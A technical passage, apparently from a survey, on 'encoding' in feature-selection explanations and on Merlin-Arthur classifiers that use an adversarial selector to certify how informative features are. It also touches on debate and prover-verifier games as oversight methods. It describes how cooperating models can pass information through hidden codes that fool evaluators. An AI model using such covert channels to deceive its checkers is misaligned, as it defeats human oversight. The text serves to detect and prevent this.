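| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With L2X's features, accuracy was hardly better than a random guess among ten digits. The pattern was similar on chest X-rays, where L2X's accuracy dropped from 75 to 54 per cent under EVAL-X. About half of the X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so guessing would be right about half the time. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and BASE-X came second with 2.29. These rankings are useful evidence because the radiologists had no part in training and could not have learned a code.

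REAL-X's two figures, 93.8 and 86.7, would be equal if training were perfect, because its predictor and EVAL-X have the same training objective. The gap probably arose because the selector searched for features on which its own predictor happened to give the right answer, including some that provided little basis for it. Selectors exploit errors in a surrogate in the same way.

Such errors are most likely with small features. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a random mask shows about 392 of them, with a standard deviation of 14. A mask with 50 visible pixels will almost never come up in training, so the evaluator must extrapolate from much fuller images. Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum may be hard to reach. They compared EVAL-X with separate models, each trained on one subset of components, and got similar evaluations, but it isn't feasible to train a model for each of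 the 2⁷⁸⁴ subsets of MNIST pixels.

The variational bound still holds with EVAL-X as the predictor q, but it does not rule out encoding, because it bounds I(class; M(x)), which includes the information in the choice of features. An imperfect evaluator can overestimate or underestimate the information in the features themselves. Random masks therefore make encoding much harder, but they guarantee that it does not affect the evaluator's probabilities only if training is perfect.

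### A definition of encoding

Until recently, researchers recognised encoding mainly from examples. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supplied a general definition. A selector encodes if, for some set of features z that it picks with positive probability,

P(class | M(x) = z) ≠ P(class | x contains z).

A selector encodes if knowing that it picked z provides information about the class beyond the fact that the input contains z. By this standard, the selector in the census example encodes slightly, although nobody trained it to.

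The definition also covers cases that look quite different from a position code. A review might read "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great". A selector that has correctly identified the review as negative can show "terrible", which usually indicates a bad film more strongly than "not great" does, even though here it describes the day. In medicine, the result of a blood test for troponin can determine which other test is useful. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan helps to predict whether a patient with chest pain will die, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector that shows only the relevant image conveys the troponin result without displaying it.

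Puli and colleagues reduce the troponin case to three independent fair bits, a, b and c. If c is 1, the class equals a with probability 0.9. If c is 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. The selector can show a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, so its choice of which bit to show encodes c. The alternatives in this table follow from the same probabilities, and all figures are in bits.

| What the selector shows | Information in the selection as a whole | H(class) plus the log score of a perfect EVAL-X | Information in the feature itself |
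| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always a | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| a or b, depending on c | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| c together with a or b, depending on c | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The third row shows the encoding selector. Even with a perfect evaluator, its estimated information is three times what its features carry. The evaluator correctly assigns probability 0.7 to the class being equal to a, given only a. But the score averages the logarithms of the evaluator's probabilities over the inputs for which the selector shows a, and in those the class equals a with probability 0.9. An auditor with a perfect evaluator could avoid this error by computing the entropy of the evaluator's probabilities, which gives the last column.

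The fourth row has the best score because c is visible and nothing remains to encode. Puli and colleagues prove that, in general, a selector with the highest possible EVAL-X score does not encode, a property they call *weak detection*. This is of little use when a limit on selection size rules out the optimum, and explanations for people usually need such a limit. With only one visible bit, the encoding selector scores higher than the ones that don't encode. A score with *strong detection* would rank every selector that doesn't encode above every one that does.

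Tests that use the leftover input fail even at weak detection. If c is 1 and the selector shows a, the remaining bits b and c carry no information about the class. ROAR and FRESH, which Puli and colleagues describe as predicting the class from what the selector leaves out, therefore give the encoding selector a perfect score. The complement predictor of Yu and colleagues would not penalize it either.

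To achieve strong detection, the paper introduces a direct measure of encoding. Among the inputs that contain a selected feature, it takes the mutual information between the class and whether the selector picked that feature, then averages this over the selected features. The result is zero exactly when there is no encoding. The researchers build a new evaluation, STRIPE-X, on this measure and prove that it achieves strong detection. They used it to uncover encoding in explanations that a large language model generated for the sentiment of film reviews. However, the proof concerns exact probabilities, which again involve all the inputs that contain a given feature. In practice, these probabilities must be estimated, and there is no known bound on the error.

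### Hiding the mask

Encoding through the mask requires the predictor to be able to tell which components are hidden. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies methods that replace hidden values with a fixed number such as zero. In its example, a café's profit depends on hot chocolate sales below 20°C and on iced drink sales above it. The selector can hide the temperature only on warm days, so that a zero in its place signals a warm day to the predictor. The explanations for those days then omit the temperature, although it matters every day. The paper derives a lower bound on how often such a scheme can misidentify the important columns, and in experiments the actual rate was often close to that bound.

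Ellinson and colleagues also criticise REAL-X, because its predictor must handle a number of subsets that grows exponentially with the number of components. Their method keeps joint training and replaces hidden values with random draws from the same column. It also blends the original value with the random one in varying proportions instead of fully showing or hiding it, which makes the whole system trainable by gradient descent. The predictor receives a plausible temperature every day, with no direct indication of whether it is real. To exploit the replacement, it would have to learn how the columns normally vary together and detect when they don't. Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in their experiments, even in strongly correlated data.

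That obstacle may be smaller for images, where a coherent patch surrounded by random pixels is easy to spot. Ellinson and colleagues state that only draws from the conditional distribution guarantee that the predictor can't distinguish real values from replacements. They chose independent draws, which lack this guarantee, because the conditional distribution is hard to model.

Even with correct conditional draws, the predictor's score would not equal the information in the features. In the three-bit example, correct conditional filling replaces the two bits hidden by the encoding selector with fresh random ones, because the bits are independent. Half the time, the first two bits of the new input agree, and the class then matches them with probability 0.9. Otherwise the predictor does no better than chance. On average it gains 0.27 bits, still more than twice the 0.12 bits in each feature.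 The excess arises because the selector always shows whichever of a and b matters.

### Measuring the information in the choice

For data simple enough to count, the amount of encoding has a lower bound. Let Pₑ be the predictor's error rate and |C| the number of classes. Fano's inequality limits how uncertain the class can be, on average, for someone who knows what the selector picked:

H(class | M(x) = z) ≤ Hb(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(|C| − 1).

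A predictor that is usually right leaves little uncertainty. If the class is much more uncertain among all the inputs that contain z, the difference must come from the selector's choice. Wäldchen and colleagues call this difference the *cooperative information*:

I_coop = max( 0, H(class | x contains z) − Hb(Pₑ) − Pₑ log₂(|C| − 1) ).

With five equally common classes, the entropy of the class is 2.32 bits. If the predictor is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, the Fano term is 0.39 bits, so completely uninformative features would imply at least 1.94 bits of encoding. A value of zero is weaker evidence, because at an error rate of 30 per cent the Fano term is 1.48 bits and almost that much encoding could go undetected.

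The researchers applied the measure to the MNIST digits 1 to 5, using either a neural network or an optimiser as the selector and ten training runs for each setting. When the selector and predictor cooperated, the error rate stayed low as the masks shrank, even though the features alone left more uncertainty about the class, so the cooperative information rose. They then added an adversarial selector, which tries to make the predictor name a wrong class, and considered predictors that it fooled on fewer than 5 per cent of inputs. With these predictors, the cooperative information fell to zero even for small masks, and the error rate on small masks was higher.

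The higher error rate loosens the Fano bound, so the zero alone would not show that the features are informative. But Wäldchen and colleagues also directly measured the uncertainty of the class given the features, and they report that the selector now produced highly informative ones. They needed the inputs that share a feature only to check this result, and training used no model of how the hidden pixels vary.

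## The case for adding an adversary: the Merlin-Arthur classifier

A selector and a predictor can settle on a code because nothing in their training penalises it. In the MNIST experiment, an adversarial selector penalised such codes, and Wäldchen and colleagues derived a guarantee from this effect. They took the idea from theoretical computer science, where researchers have long studied how to get reliable answers from a source that may lie.

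### Proofs from an untrusted source

In an *interactive proof*, a powerful *prover* tries to convince a *verifier* that a statement is true. The verifier has limited computing power and no reason to trust the prover. Suppose the statement is that 8,051 is not prime. The prover can send the number 83, and the verifier only has to divide to find that 8,051 = 83 × 97. If 8,051 were prime, no message from the prover would pass this check.

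*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the standard definition of an interactive proof system, which goes back to Goldwasser and colleagues (1985). If the statement is true, the honest prover must convince the verifier with probability at least 1 − ε_c, where ε_c is the *completeness error*. If it is false, no prover may convince the verifier with probability above ε_s, the *soundness error*. The proof system is valid if the two errors add up to less than 1. Merlin-Arthur protocols are a simple version in which the prover, Merlin, sends a single message and the verifier, Arthur, checks it.

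In feature selection, the statement to be proved is that an input belongs to a certain class. The proof is a feature, which is the only part of the input that Arthur sees.

### Two precursors

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses an adversary to prevent encoding in text. The system has three networks for each class. One selector receives texts that belong to the class, another receives texts that don't, and both are trained to pick words that make the text look as if it belongs. The third network receives only the picked words and estimates which selector they came from.

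A code made of commas and full stops fails in this game because almost every text contains both. The opposing selector can show them just as often, so the third network can only guess. A word like "delicious" is harder to match. The helpful selector might find it in 30 per cent of positive reviews, while its opponent finds it in only 5 per cent of negative ones. Chang and colleagues prove that the helpful selector does best by showing words that are more common in its own class. Under a limit on length, it picks the set of words that maximises a class-specific version of mutual information.

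Chang and colleagues' proof assumes that words occur independently of one another once the class is known, that the selectors decide on each word separately, and that all the networks play optimally. Wäldchen and colleagues reply that if features were independent, one could model the data directly. They add that a selector needs context, because the importance of a word depends on the words around it. Chang and colleagues did let their selectors use context in the experiments. The theorem also covers only optimal play, so it doesn't show how informative the features of an imperfect system are. A guarantee for more than two classes was left to future work.

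Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, asked when this kind of training produces a reliable proof system. In their game, one prover argues for the answer "yes" on every input, so it helps the verifier when "yes" is right and misleads it otherwise. One task is to tell whether the plus sign in a small image is red or blue. The verifier can look at only part of the image, and the prover suggests where. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages to fool it. The attack worked about 1 per cent of the time, but it always worked against a verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover.

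Anil and colleagues' theory concerns equilibria, which are outcomes where no player has a reason to change strategy. It assumes that a perfect verifier strategy exists, one that no prover can fool and that some prover can always convince of the right answer. The result depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the verifier does, before the input arrives, every equilibrium is a perfect proof system. If the prover does, its best option is to send messages that reveal nothing. If both commit at once, a perfect proof system is an equilibrium, but there can also be a useless equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover. They warn that systems deployed before they reach equilibrium could behave unexpectedly.

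Many classification problems have no perfect strategy. If Merlin can show only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, some digits will look alike, and Arthur must either make mistakes or decline to answer. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that equilibria and valid proof systems may no longer correspond once the verifier is allowed some errors. In a game with four possible inputs, they find a valid proof system that is not an equilibrium. For some input frequencies, the game's only equilibrium is not a valid proof system.

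Wäldchen and colleagues therefore take the players as they are at some point in training, without relying on equilibria. They measure how often Arthur fails and work out what the failure rates imply about the features.

### The three players and the two error rates

*Arthur* is a classifier that receives one feature and answers with a class or with "don't know". The feature comes from one of two selectors, *Merlin* or *Morgana*, and Arthur has no indication of which one sent it. Both selectors see the whole input and know its true class. Merlin tries to get Arthur to name the right class, while Morgana tries to get it to name a wrong one.

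Write M(x) for the feature that Merlin picks from the input x and M̂(x) for the one that Morgana picks. The error rates are

completeness error = the larger, over the two classes, of P( Arthur does not give the right class on M(x) ),

soundness error = the larger, over the two classes, of P( Arthur gives the wrong class on M̂(x) ).

"Don't know" counts as a failure on Merlin's features but not on Morgana's. An Arthur that always declines has a soundness error of 0 but a completeness error of 1, so it gains nothing by doing so. Without this answer, Morgana could hide the entire input and Arthur would still have to name a class, which would be wrong for every input of the other class. Wäldchen and colleagues compare soundness to robustness against small changes in an image. Hiding part of a boat may leave a classifier unsure, but it should not make the classifier label the boat as something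 else.

Measuring each error on the worse class prevents a similar trick. If 90 per cent of inputs belong to class A, an Arthur that always answers "A" is right 90 per cent of the time. But its completeness and soundness errors are both 1, because it is wrong on every input from class B.

This arrangement has fewer players than Chang and colleagues' system, which needs three networks per class. A single Arthur for all classes can reuse what it learns about edges and corners, and it can exploit the fact that each image has only one class. Anil and colleagues went further and merged the two selectors into one prover. Wäldchen and colleagues kept them apart because Merlin always supports the right class, while a prover that argues for a random class would support the right one only a tenth of the time with ten classes. Later work, including *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which uses concepts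 instead of pixels as features, also kept all three players.

### Boats and islands

Wäldchen and colleagues explain the effect of Morgana with a dataset of boats and islands. Every image shows sea and sky, so neither reveals the class. Without an adversary, Merlin can show a piece of sea for every boat and a piece of sky for every island. Arthur learns to answer "boat" to sea and "island" to sky and is always right. In *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability*, Turan (2023) gives the probability of "boat" given sea as 1 among the features that Merlin sends, but 0.5 among the original images. In the original images, sea therefore carries 0 bits of information about the class.

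Now Morgana joins the game, and the strategies change in four stages.

1. Morgana sends the sky from a boat image, and Arthur answers "island". The same trick with the sea works on every island. The completeness error is still 0, but the soundness error is 1.
2. Arthur starts to answer "don't know" when Morgana sends sea or sky, and the soundness error falls to 0.
3. Arthur can't tell who sent a feature, so Merlin's pieces of sea and sky now get the same "don't know". The code has stopped working, and the completeness error rises to 1.
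4. Merlin switches to features that occur in only one class, such as part of the boat itself. Arthur can safely name a class for these, because no island image contains anything that Morgana could use to imitate them. Both errors are now 0.

The code fails because it uses features that occur in both classes. If Arthur assigns such a feature to one class, Morgana can find it in an input from the other. In the example of the two black pixels, where the visible pixel's position signals the class, Morgana would show the other pixel and fool Arthur on every image. In a test on census data, a Merlin penalised for showing a person's sex used a similar code, showing education for men and working hours for women. Training against Morgana led it to show the sex column instead.

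### Training the players

During training, Arthur outputs a probability for each class and for "don't know". For an input with true class c and a feature z, let A_c(z) be the probability of the right class and A_0(z) the probability of "don't know". The two losses are

L_Merlin = −log A_c(z), for z = M(x),

L_Morgana = −log( A_0(z) + A_c(z) ), for z = M̂(x).

Arthur minimises a weighted average of the two,

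(1 − γ) L_Merlin + γ L_Morgana,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Merlin minimises L_Merlin and Morgana maximises L_Morgana.

The boats show what γ does. Suppose that both classes are equally common, and that Merlin sends sea for every boat and Morgana sends sea for every island. Let q be the probability with which Arthur answers "boat" to sea, and let the rest go to "don't know". Arthur's loss on this feature is proportional to

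−(1 − γ) log q − γ log(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 1 − γ. With γ = 0, Arthur accepts the code completely. With γ = 0.75, which Wäldchen and colleagues used for experiments on MNIST, Arthur answers "boat" with probability 0.25 and "don't know" with probability 0.75. In this example, "don't know" is the likelier answer whenever γ exceeds 0.5, and the researchers always chose a value above 0.5 to ensure good soundness. At q = 0.25, Merlin's loss on sea is 2 bits. Part of the boat can bring it close to 0, so Merlin has a reason to change features.

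Arthur first trains alone on complete images. Then, for each training image, Merlin and Morgana each choose a mask that shows at most k pixels, and the hidden pixels get a fixed or random value. Arthur classifies both masked images and adjusts its parameters to lower the combined loss. If Merlin and Morgana are networks, they also adjust their parameters, each for its own goal. After a pass through the data, Arthur trains on the complete images again, and the cycle repeats.

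Wäldchen and colleagues built the selectors in several ways. In one version, each selector is an optimiser that searches for a new mask for every image. It uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which starts from a mask with values between 0 and 1 and repeatedly moves it towards whichever allowed mask scores best according to the gradient. After up to 200 steps, the selector shows the k pixels with the highest values and hides the rest. In another version, each selector is a U-Net, a network designed to mark regions in images. A U-Net quickly produces a mask in a single pass, but it has to learn from the training images what a good mask looks like.

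A Morgana network is hard to train against a good Arthur. When no feature fools Arthur, the network has nothing useful to learn from and its training diverges. If Arthur later develops a weakness, the network needs time to find it, whereas an optimiser can find it at once. The researchers therefore tried a hybrid with a network for Merlin and an optimiser for Morgana. They also tried one network per class, shared by Merlin and Morgana. This was considerably less stable, although they had hoped it would be more stable.

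Training is not guaranteed to succeed. For neural networks with two or more layers, finding small features with high precision is NP-hard, even approximately, so an efficient method that always works is very unlikely to exist. Wäldchen and colleagues respond that gradient descent does not guarantee an accurate ordinary classifier either, but a test set shows whether it has produced one. The completeness and soundness errors similarly show whether Merlin-Arthur training has succeeded. If the players keep changing their strategies, a researcher can save a version with low error rates and apply the theory to that version.

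### The theorem for a perfect Morgana

Suppose Morgana is perfect, meaning that it finds a feature that makes Arthur name the wrong class whenever the input contains one. Say that Arthur *fails* on an input if he does not name the right class when given Merlin's feature, or if Morgana gets him to name the wrong one. Let ε be the share of inputs on which Arthur fails. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that some set D′ contains at least 1 − ε of the data and that, among the inputs in D′, every feature Merlin selects has a precision of 1, so it determines the class completely.

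The proof takes five steps.

1. Remove every input on which Arthur fails, and call the remaining set D′. It makes up a share 1 − ε of the data.
2. Take any input y in D′, and let z be the feature that Merlin picks from it. Arthur does not fail on y, so Arthur's answer to z is the class of y.
3. Suppose that D′ also held an input x that contains z but belongs to the other class.
4. Morgana could then send z from x. Arthur sees only z and gives the same answer as before, which is the wrong class for x.
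5. Since Morgana is perfect, Arthur would fail on x, and step 1 would have removed it. So there is no such x, and all inputs in D′ that contain z have the class of y.

The argument requires Arthur's answer to depend only on the feature, so Arthur must not know whether Merlin or Morgana sent it. It also requires each input to have a single true class. This nearly holds for the census data, where only 0.6 per cent of records have the same entries as another record with a different income. Merlin can follow any strategy, because a bad one only increases ε. Wäldchen and colleagues state the theorem for two classes and the best possible Arthur, but the same steps work for any fixed Arthur. They also work for more classes if Morgana wins whenever Arthur names a wrong class.

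Arthur fails only if Merlin's feature doesn't convince him of the correct class or Morgana's feature fools him, so ε is at most the sum of the completeness error and the soundness error. If these errors are 3 and 2 per cent, D′ covers at least 95 per cent of the data.

The proof does not refer to how the hidden part of an input varies. An auditor can also estimate ε without finding any two inputs that share a feature, because Morgana attacks each test input separately. The accuracy of the estimate depends only on the number of test inputs.

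The perfect Morgana is the difficult requirement, because it generally has to try every feature of an input. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that this is feasible for small tables, which are common in recruitment and criminal justice. The full census data has 14 columns, so each record has 3,432 features of exactly seven columns and 9,908 of seven or fewer. To try all 9,908 on each of 10,000 test records, Morgana would have to call Arthur about 99 million times, which is manageable for a small network. An auditor could run this search without trusting whoever trained Merlin. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and there are more than 10⁷⁹ ways to choose 50 of them, which is too many to try.

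### Fish and fruit

The average precision on the full dataset can be less than 1 − ε, so the theorem can't use that simpler bound. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with a dataset of 14 images, with six different fish and six different fruits.

| | Class A | Class B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images with one object | six, each with a different fish | six, each with a different fruit |
| Images with six objects | one, with all the fruits | one, with all the fish |

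Suppose a feature is a single object. Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B wherever possible, and Arthur answers "A" to any fish and "B" to any fruit. This works for the 12 images with one object. It fails for the image with all the fruits, which belongs to class A but has no fish for Merlin to show. Morgana can show any fruit from it, and Arthur will answer "B". The image with all the fish fails in the same way. Arthur therefore fails on 2 of the 14 images, so ε = 1/7.

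Yet no single object is informative about the class. Each fish appears in exactly two images, once alone in class A and once with the other fish in class B, so it has a precision of 0.5 and carries 0 bits of information. The same is true of each fruit. A bound of 1 − ε would guarantee an average precision of at least 0.86. The gap grows with more objects. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, Arthur would fail on only 1 per cent of the images, but every feature would still have a precision of 0.5.

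The theorem remains correct because D′ leaves out the two crowded images. In the other 12, fish occur only in class A and fruits only in class B. The image with all six fish is only one fourteenth of the data, but each fish appears in just one other image, so removing that image raises the precision of every fish from 0.5 to 1. An auditor who read the theorem as a statement about the full dataset would credit each fish with 1 bit of information when it has none.

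Merlin and Arthur are again using a code. Morgana can expose it only in images of the other class that contain the same features, and those features are all in a single image. Wäldchen and colleagues call this kind of imbalance *asymmetric feature correlation*, or κ. It is 6 in this dataset, and any bound for the full data has to allow for it.

### Two other ways to use an adversary

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two agents take turns making statements and a judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. They hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their experiment on MNIST, the agents argued about a digit by revealing pixels, which raised the accuracy of a judge that could see only six pixels from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

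In a debate, the judge sees what both sides reveal about the same input. Wäldchen and colleagues show that this can protect a code instead of exposing it. Their counterexample is a chain of inputs in which neighbours belong to opposite classes and share one feature. Two bits are enough to show how it works. Class A consists of 00 and 11, class B of 01 and 10, and all four inputs are equally common. A feature is the value of one bit and its position. Each feature occurs once in each class, so on its own it carries no information about the class.

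Merlin shows the second bit if the class is A and the first bit if it is B. If Morgana reveals the other bit, Arthur knows the whole input and can work out the class. If Morgana repeats Merlin's bit or reveals nothing, Arthur sees only one bit and reads the class from its position. Arthur is right whatever Morgana does, even though the bit Merlin offers as the explanation is uninformative on its own.

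The code fails if Arthur has to judge each feature separately. Morgana can then show the first bit of 00, and Arthur will answer "B". Even with the best strategy for one-bit features, Arthur would fail on half of the inputs. In Wäldchen and colleagues' longer chain, the best strategy still has completeness and soundness errors of one third. Debate may well be better for reaching correct answers, and in complexity theory it can solve at least as large a class of problems as a Merlin-Arthur protocol can. But a judge's accuracy in a debate doesn't guarantee that either side's features are informative.

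The other design gives the adversary the part of the input that was not selected, as in the complement predictor of Yu and colleagues. This encourages larger selections, because the selector has to remove all the evidence from the leftover input, while Merlin only has to show enough to convince Arthur. The selector can still use a code despite this adversary. In the four film reviews, it used the word "The" to reverse the meaning of the adjective.

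Morgana defeats this code on all four reviews. For "The film was very good", Morgana shows "The" and "good", and Arthur answers "negative". For "The film was not good", Morgana shows only "good", and Arthur answers "positive". The leftover adversary can't do this because it can use only what the selector leaves behind, while Morgana can choose any feature in the input. Merlin would do better to show "very good" or "not good", which each occur in only one review. Wäldchen and colleagues think a careful reformulation might repair the leftover design, since the words in the code overlap with informative ones.

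The fish and fruit example is also a problem for the leftover design. When the selector shows the only fish in an image, the adversary gets an empty picture and has to guess. It can determine the class with certainty only for the two crowded images, where five objects remain. A bound for this design would therefore also have to include κ, and would still need a further condition to rule out the film reviews.

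## The bound when no player is perfect

The theorem for a perfect Morgana guarantees nothing about the full dataset, as the fish and fruit images show. It also requires a Morgana who finds a misleading feature whenever one exists, which is not feasible for images. Wäldchen and colleagues deal with both problems by adding two numbers to the bound. The first, κ, measures how well the data can hide a code like the one in the fish and fruit example. The second, α, measures how good Morgana is compared with Merlin.

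### Asymmetric feature correlation

In the fish and fruit dataset, any given fish appears in one sixth of the fish images in class A, but in all of them in class B, which has only one fish image. The ratio of these shares, 6, measures how much more the fish are bunched together in class B.

The general definition works the same way for any set of features F. Call the class that Merlin uses these features to indicate their *own class*. For a feature z in F, let

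κ(z, F) = P( x contains z | x is in the other class and contains a member of F ) / P( x contains z | x is in the own class and contains a member of F ).

To get one number for the whole set, draw a random input y from the own class that contains a member of F. Take the largest κ(z, F) among the members of F that y contains, and average over y. The *asymmetric feature correlation* of the dataset is the largest average that any set can produce, in either class:

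κ = max over own class and F of E_y [ max over z in F and in y of κ(z, F) ].

The fish in each single-fish image has a ratio of 6, so the average for the set of all fish is 6. No other set has a higher average, because κ can't exceed the number of features in one input, which is six here. A set containing a single feature that occurs in both classes has a ratio of 1, so κ is normally at least 1.

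If we replace the crowded fish image with six images that each show one fish, every fish appears in one sixth of the fish images in both classes, and the ratio for this set falls to 1. The fish are as uninformative as before, but Morgana can now use them to fool Arthur on six images instead of one. This raises the soundness error from 1/7 to 1/2, which exposes the code.

### Relative success rate

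Morgana doesn't have to be perfect for a bound to hold. It is enough if she can find the features that Merlin uses, at a rate comparable to Merlin's. Let F_M be the set of features that Merlin sends from the own class and that convince Arthur of this class. The *relative success rate* α is the smaller, over the two choices of own class, of

P( Arthur names the own class on M̂(x) | x is in the other class and contains a member of F_M ) / P( Arthur names the own class on M(x) | x is in the own class and contains a member of F_M ).

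Suppose that 500 of 10,000 island images contain a feature that Merlin has successfully used as evidence for a boat. Morgana gets Arthur to answer "boat" on 240 of these 500, or 48 per cent. Merlin succeeds on 96 per cent of the boat images that contain such a feature. The ratio of Morgana's success rate to Merlin's is 0.5, and this is α if the ratio is no lower with the classes swapped. If Morgana succeeds on no other island images, an auditor measures a soundness error of 2.4 per cent, although 5 per cent of the island images contain a feature that would fool Arthur. When α is low, the measured soundness error understates how often such features occur.

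If Morgana is perfect, she succeeds on every input in the numerator, so α is at least 1. She may also fool Arthur with features that Merlin never uses. This can raise the soundness error and weaken the bound, but the theorem doesn't require her to look for such features.

### The theorem and its proof

Write εc for the completeness error and εs for the soundness error. Let B be the *class imbalance*, which is the probability of the more common class divided by that of the less common one. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

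average precision ≥ 1 − εc − (κ εs/α) / (1 − εc + κ εs/(αB)).

This bound applies to the full dataset, with no inputs removed. It holds for any strategies Arthur, Merlin and Morgana follow, although poor strategies make it weak.

The proof treats one class at a time. As a running example, suppose both errors are 10 per cent, the classes are balanced, κ = 2 and α = 1.

Whenever Merlin convinces Arthur of the right class, the input contains the feature Merlin sent, which belongs to F_M. By completeness, the features in F_M therefore cover at least a share 1 − εc of their own class, or 90 per cent in the example.

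Soundness limits how much of the other class they cover. Arthur gives the same answer to a feature wherever it comes from, so every input of the other class that contains a member of F_M is one on which Morgana could fool him. If she were perfect, the covered share would be at most εs. An imperfect Morgana may miss some of these inputs, and α corrects for this. Rearranging its definition gives

(share of other class covered) / (share of own class covered) ≤ εs / ( α (1 − εc) ).

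In the example, the ratio is at most 1/9, so at least 90 per cent of the inputs that contain any of the features belong to the features' class. The features are therefore good evidence as a set. For balanced classes and a perfect Morgana, Wäldchen writes the precision of the set as 1 − εs/(1 − εc + εs), which an auditor can calculate from the two error rates. But Merlin shows Arthur one feature at a time, and a single feature can be much less precise than the set. In the fish and fruit dataset, six of the seven images with a fish belong to the same class, so the set of fish has a precision of 6/7, although each fish has a precision of 0.5.

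The share of a class that contains z equals the share that contains any member of F_M, multiplied by the share of those inputs that contain z. The ratio of the other class's share to the own class's share for z is therefore the ratio for the whole set times κ(z, F_M). The average of κ(z, F_M) over the own-class inputs that contain a member of F_M is at most κ, so the ratio for single features is on average at most κ/α × εs/(1 − εc), or 2/9 in the example. The proof uses κ only for the set of features that Merlin sends successfully, and the maximum over all sets is a precaution.

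Bayes' rule turns this ratio into a probability. If a feature is t times as common in the other class as in its own, and the classes are balanced, then an input that contains it belongs to the other class with probability t/(1 + t). This function is concave, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at most its value at the average t. Inserting the bound on t gives

t/(1 + t) ≤ (κ εs/α) / (1 − εc + κ εs/α),

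which is 2/11, or 0.18, in the example.

That figure covers only the features that convince Arthur. Nothing is known about the features Merlin sends when he fails, so the proof uses the worst case, a precision of 0. This lowers the average precision by at most another εc, so in the example it is at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.18 = 0.72.

If one class is more common than the other, t also contains the ratio of the class probabilities. In the denominator, the proof replaces this ratio with its smallest possible value, 1/B, which can only weaken the bound. In the numerator, the ratio cancels when the results for the two classes are averaged, weighted by the class probabilities.

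### What the bound guarantees in numbers

The theorem's bound depends on κ and α only through the ratio κ/α. This table gives the guaranteed average precision for balanced classes, with the guaranteed information in brackets.

| κ/α | Both errors 10% | Both errors 5% | Both errors 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 (0.28 bits) | 0.90 (0.53 bits) | 0.98 (0.86 bits) |
| 2 | 0.72 (0.14 bits) | 0.85 (0.40 bits) | 0.97 (0.81 bits) |
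| 6 | 0.50 (0 bits) | 0.71 (0.13 bits) | 0.93 (0.64 bits) |

With errors of 10 per cent, increasing κ/α from 1 to 2 halves the guaranteed information, and at 6 there is no guarantee. With errors of 1 per cent, increasing κ/α from 1 to 6 reduces the guaranteed information by only a quarter. When the completeness error is close to zero, the guarantee disappears once the soundness error reaches α/κ, so a soundness error of 1 per cent leaves some guarantee for any κ/α below about 100.

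The completeness error lowers the bound by roughly its own size, whereas the soundness error is multiplied by κ/α. If κ/α is 6, a completeness error of 10 per cent and a soundness error of 1 per cent guarantee a precision of at least 0.84. Swapping the two errors lowers the guarantee to 0.61. This is a reason to train Arthur mainly against Morgana, as Wäldchen and colleagues did, even if he then declines to answer more often.

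Class imbalance has little direct effect on the precision bound when κ/α is small. With three quarters of the inputs in one class, errors of 10 per cent and κ/α = 1, the guaranteed precision is 0.79, compared with 0.80 for balanced classes. But the guaranteed information falls from 0.28 bits to 0.08, because the class is less uncertain to begin with.

Some later work leaves out the constants κ and α. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to language models that answer questions from documents, and gives the bound as approximately 1 − εc − εs/(1 − εc + εs). It reports a guarantee of 0.28 bits when completeness and soundness are each 90 per cent. This is the table's figure for κ/α = 1, and it holds only if κ/α is at most 1. We can't tell from the two error rates whether κ and α are favourable in practice.

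Parcalabescu, one of the paper's authors, writes in a blog post also called *Bounding Hallucinations* that a weak Morgana makes the guaranteed figure pessimistic but not wrong. In the theorem, the opposite happens. A weak Morgana fools Arthur less often, which lowers the measured soundness error and makes the result too optimistic unless one divides by α. The difference is partly due to the post's stricter definition of soundness, under which Arthur must decline whenever Morgana has prepared the document, and even a correct answer counts as a failure. If Morgana fails to remove the decisive sentence, Arthur will answer correctly and the measured error goes up, which makes the figure pessimistic. But if she removes the sentence without leaving the most misleading remainder, Arthur declines more often than he would against a stronger opponent, and the measured error is again too low.

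### How much the bound gives away

A proof that assumes the worst at several points might give a bound far below anything that can happen. Wäldchen and colleagues show that this is not so when κ is large, by extending the fish and fruit dataset to n fish and n fruits. Merlin and Arthur fail on one image in n + 1 in each class, so both errors are 1/(n + 1). Morgana always finds a fish or fruit that fools Arthur if there is one, which makes α equal to 1, and κ is n. The theorem then gives

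average precision ≥ 1 − 1/(n + 1) − 1/2 = 1/2 − 1/(n + 1).

The true average precision is 1/2 for every n, so the bound approaches the true value as n grows. The gap equals the completeness error, which the proof subtracts in full even though the objects Merlin shows on the crowded images are no less precise than the others.

The same formula covers two smaller examples. The chain of inputs from the argument about debate has a κ of 2. A dataset by Wäldchen, in which each image shows one or many letters or digits, has a κ of 4.

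| Dataset | κ | Each error | Bound | Bound if κ is taken as 1 | True average precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of inputs | 2 | 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Letters and digits | 4 | 1/5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Six fish, six fruits | 6 | 1/7 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
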